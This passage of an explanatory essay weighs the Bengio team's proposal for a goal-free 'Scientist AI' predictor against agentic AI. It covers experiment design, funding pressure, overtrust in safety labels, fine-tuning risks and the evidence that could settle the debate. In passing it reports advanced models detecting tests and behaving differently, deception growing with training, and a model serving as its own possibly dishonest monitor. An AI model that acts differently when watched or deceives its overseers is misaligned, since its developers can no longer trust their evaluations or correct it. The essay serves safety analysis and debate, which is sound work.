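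Being able to run experiments does give agents one clear advantage. Bengio answers that a good predictor can calculate how informative an experiment would be. Suppose two theories of how a tumour grows are equally likely. An experiment that would give the same result under both provides no information, while one that would settle the question provides one bit. The predictor can calculate this without having the goal of finding the answer, and somebody else can run the experiment. It can also learn from records of what happened when people or other AI systems acted, including randomized trials.

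In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow software around the predictor to search databases and run simulations, as long as this serves the current question and doesn't train the predictor to steer the world. The predictor itself remains free of agency, but the whole system is more agentic than a plain oracle, so the design recovers some of the lost efficiency only by giving up part of the restriction.

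Bengio's team also disputes that goals become more likely with scale. They say the Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power because training gets closer to its single best solution, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception with more training. But a guarantee about the limit is weak evidence of whether q rises or falls between ten units of computing power and a hundred.

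Time is a more immediate problem. When Wiblin recorded the interview in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thought a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. According to Wiblin, critics worry that leading AI systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. If they are right, the restriction won't hold, even if the finished predictor never develops a goal.

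### When a safety label makes people careless

So far the restriction has never made things worse, except through its cost. It could do so if people trusted a restricted system too much. Suppose hospitals let an oracle set drug doses without review because it is certified as having no goals, although they would never trust an agent that far. If goals did appear, the chance of catastrophe might be 35% instead of 20%. The risk under restriction would then be

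(1 − q) × 0.02 + q × 0.35,

which is more than the agent's 20% once q exceeds about 0.55. At a q of 0.9 it is about 32%. The restriction would still be worthwhile at low values of q, so false assurance makes the decision depend on q even more.

The public description of a system can be stronger than the evidence. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a "formal safety case" for the Scientist AI. The paper behind it relies on a bound that, as its authors acknowledge, nobody can calculate directly. A hospital manager who saw only the headline could still think a finished product had been certified.

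LawZero plans to fine-tune existing models on its converted data, because that costs far less than training from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantee, though he thought the result would probably be fine. If the original model had picked up a hidden goal, the extra training might not remove it. The fine-tuned model could have the same name as one trained from scratch, so buyers would need to know which they were getting.

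But people also trust agents too much. Wiblin said that Anthropic appeared to be using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and wondered why a company that didn't trust a model would trust it as its own monitor. Bengio compared a dishonest monitor to a prison guard who can be bribed. He added that the most advanced models detect when people are testing them and behave differently, so a company could fix every problem its tests revealed and still be wrong about the model. If people rely on a system's judgement, a predictor built differently is probably a better choice, even if its label is slightly overstated.

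### What evidence would change people's minds?

Bengio's team suggests searching for dangerous predictors directly and also checking whether the features that guide training, such as the gradients used to adjust the network, could help someone identify them. If those features could help, Bengio should be less confident, because training might be concentrating on dangerous predictors without anyone intending it.

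LawZero's planned experiments address the question of computing power more directly. Its researchers want to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. They also want to fine-tune larger models and see whether deception falls steadily as training continues. The extra-computing objection would be much weaker if honesty improved and ability stayed the same, but a big drop in ability would support it.

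The drop may be hard to measure. Bengio said his team had found that most openly available models do worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training might therefore have nothing to do with the method.

Evidence from small models can't settle whether the safeguards would fail at superhuman levels, as the critic expects. A trend would be more useful. If signs of goal-seeking stayed flat as predictors improved, the critic would have less reason to expect a sudden change. If they grew at every step, even from a very low level, MacDermott's ranking of training methods would be less reassuring, because it compares the methods without measuring how each one's results change as systems become more capable.

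Soares and Yudkowsky would have more reason to reconsider if a predictor without goals helped people do something as hard and messy as curing a cancer, through steps that doctors could understand and test. Their view would gain support if the useful answers kept being programs that people had to run without understanding them, however honest the predictor was.

These experiments would not show whether a restriction will hold, because that depends on whether countries can detect a secret project to build agents and whether they would stop one of their own. A treaty with inspections that caught violators and survived for several years would be good evidence that s can be well below 1. It would also be good evidence if a large company gave up a profitable agent in favour of a predictor, though Bengio thinks this would take a working demonstration first.
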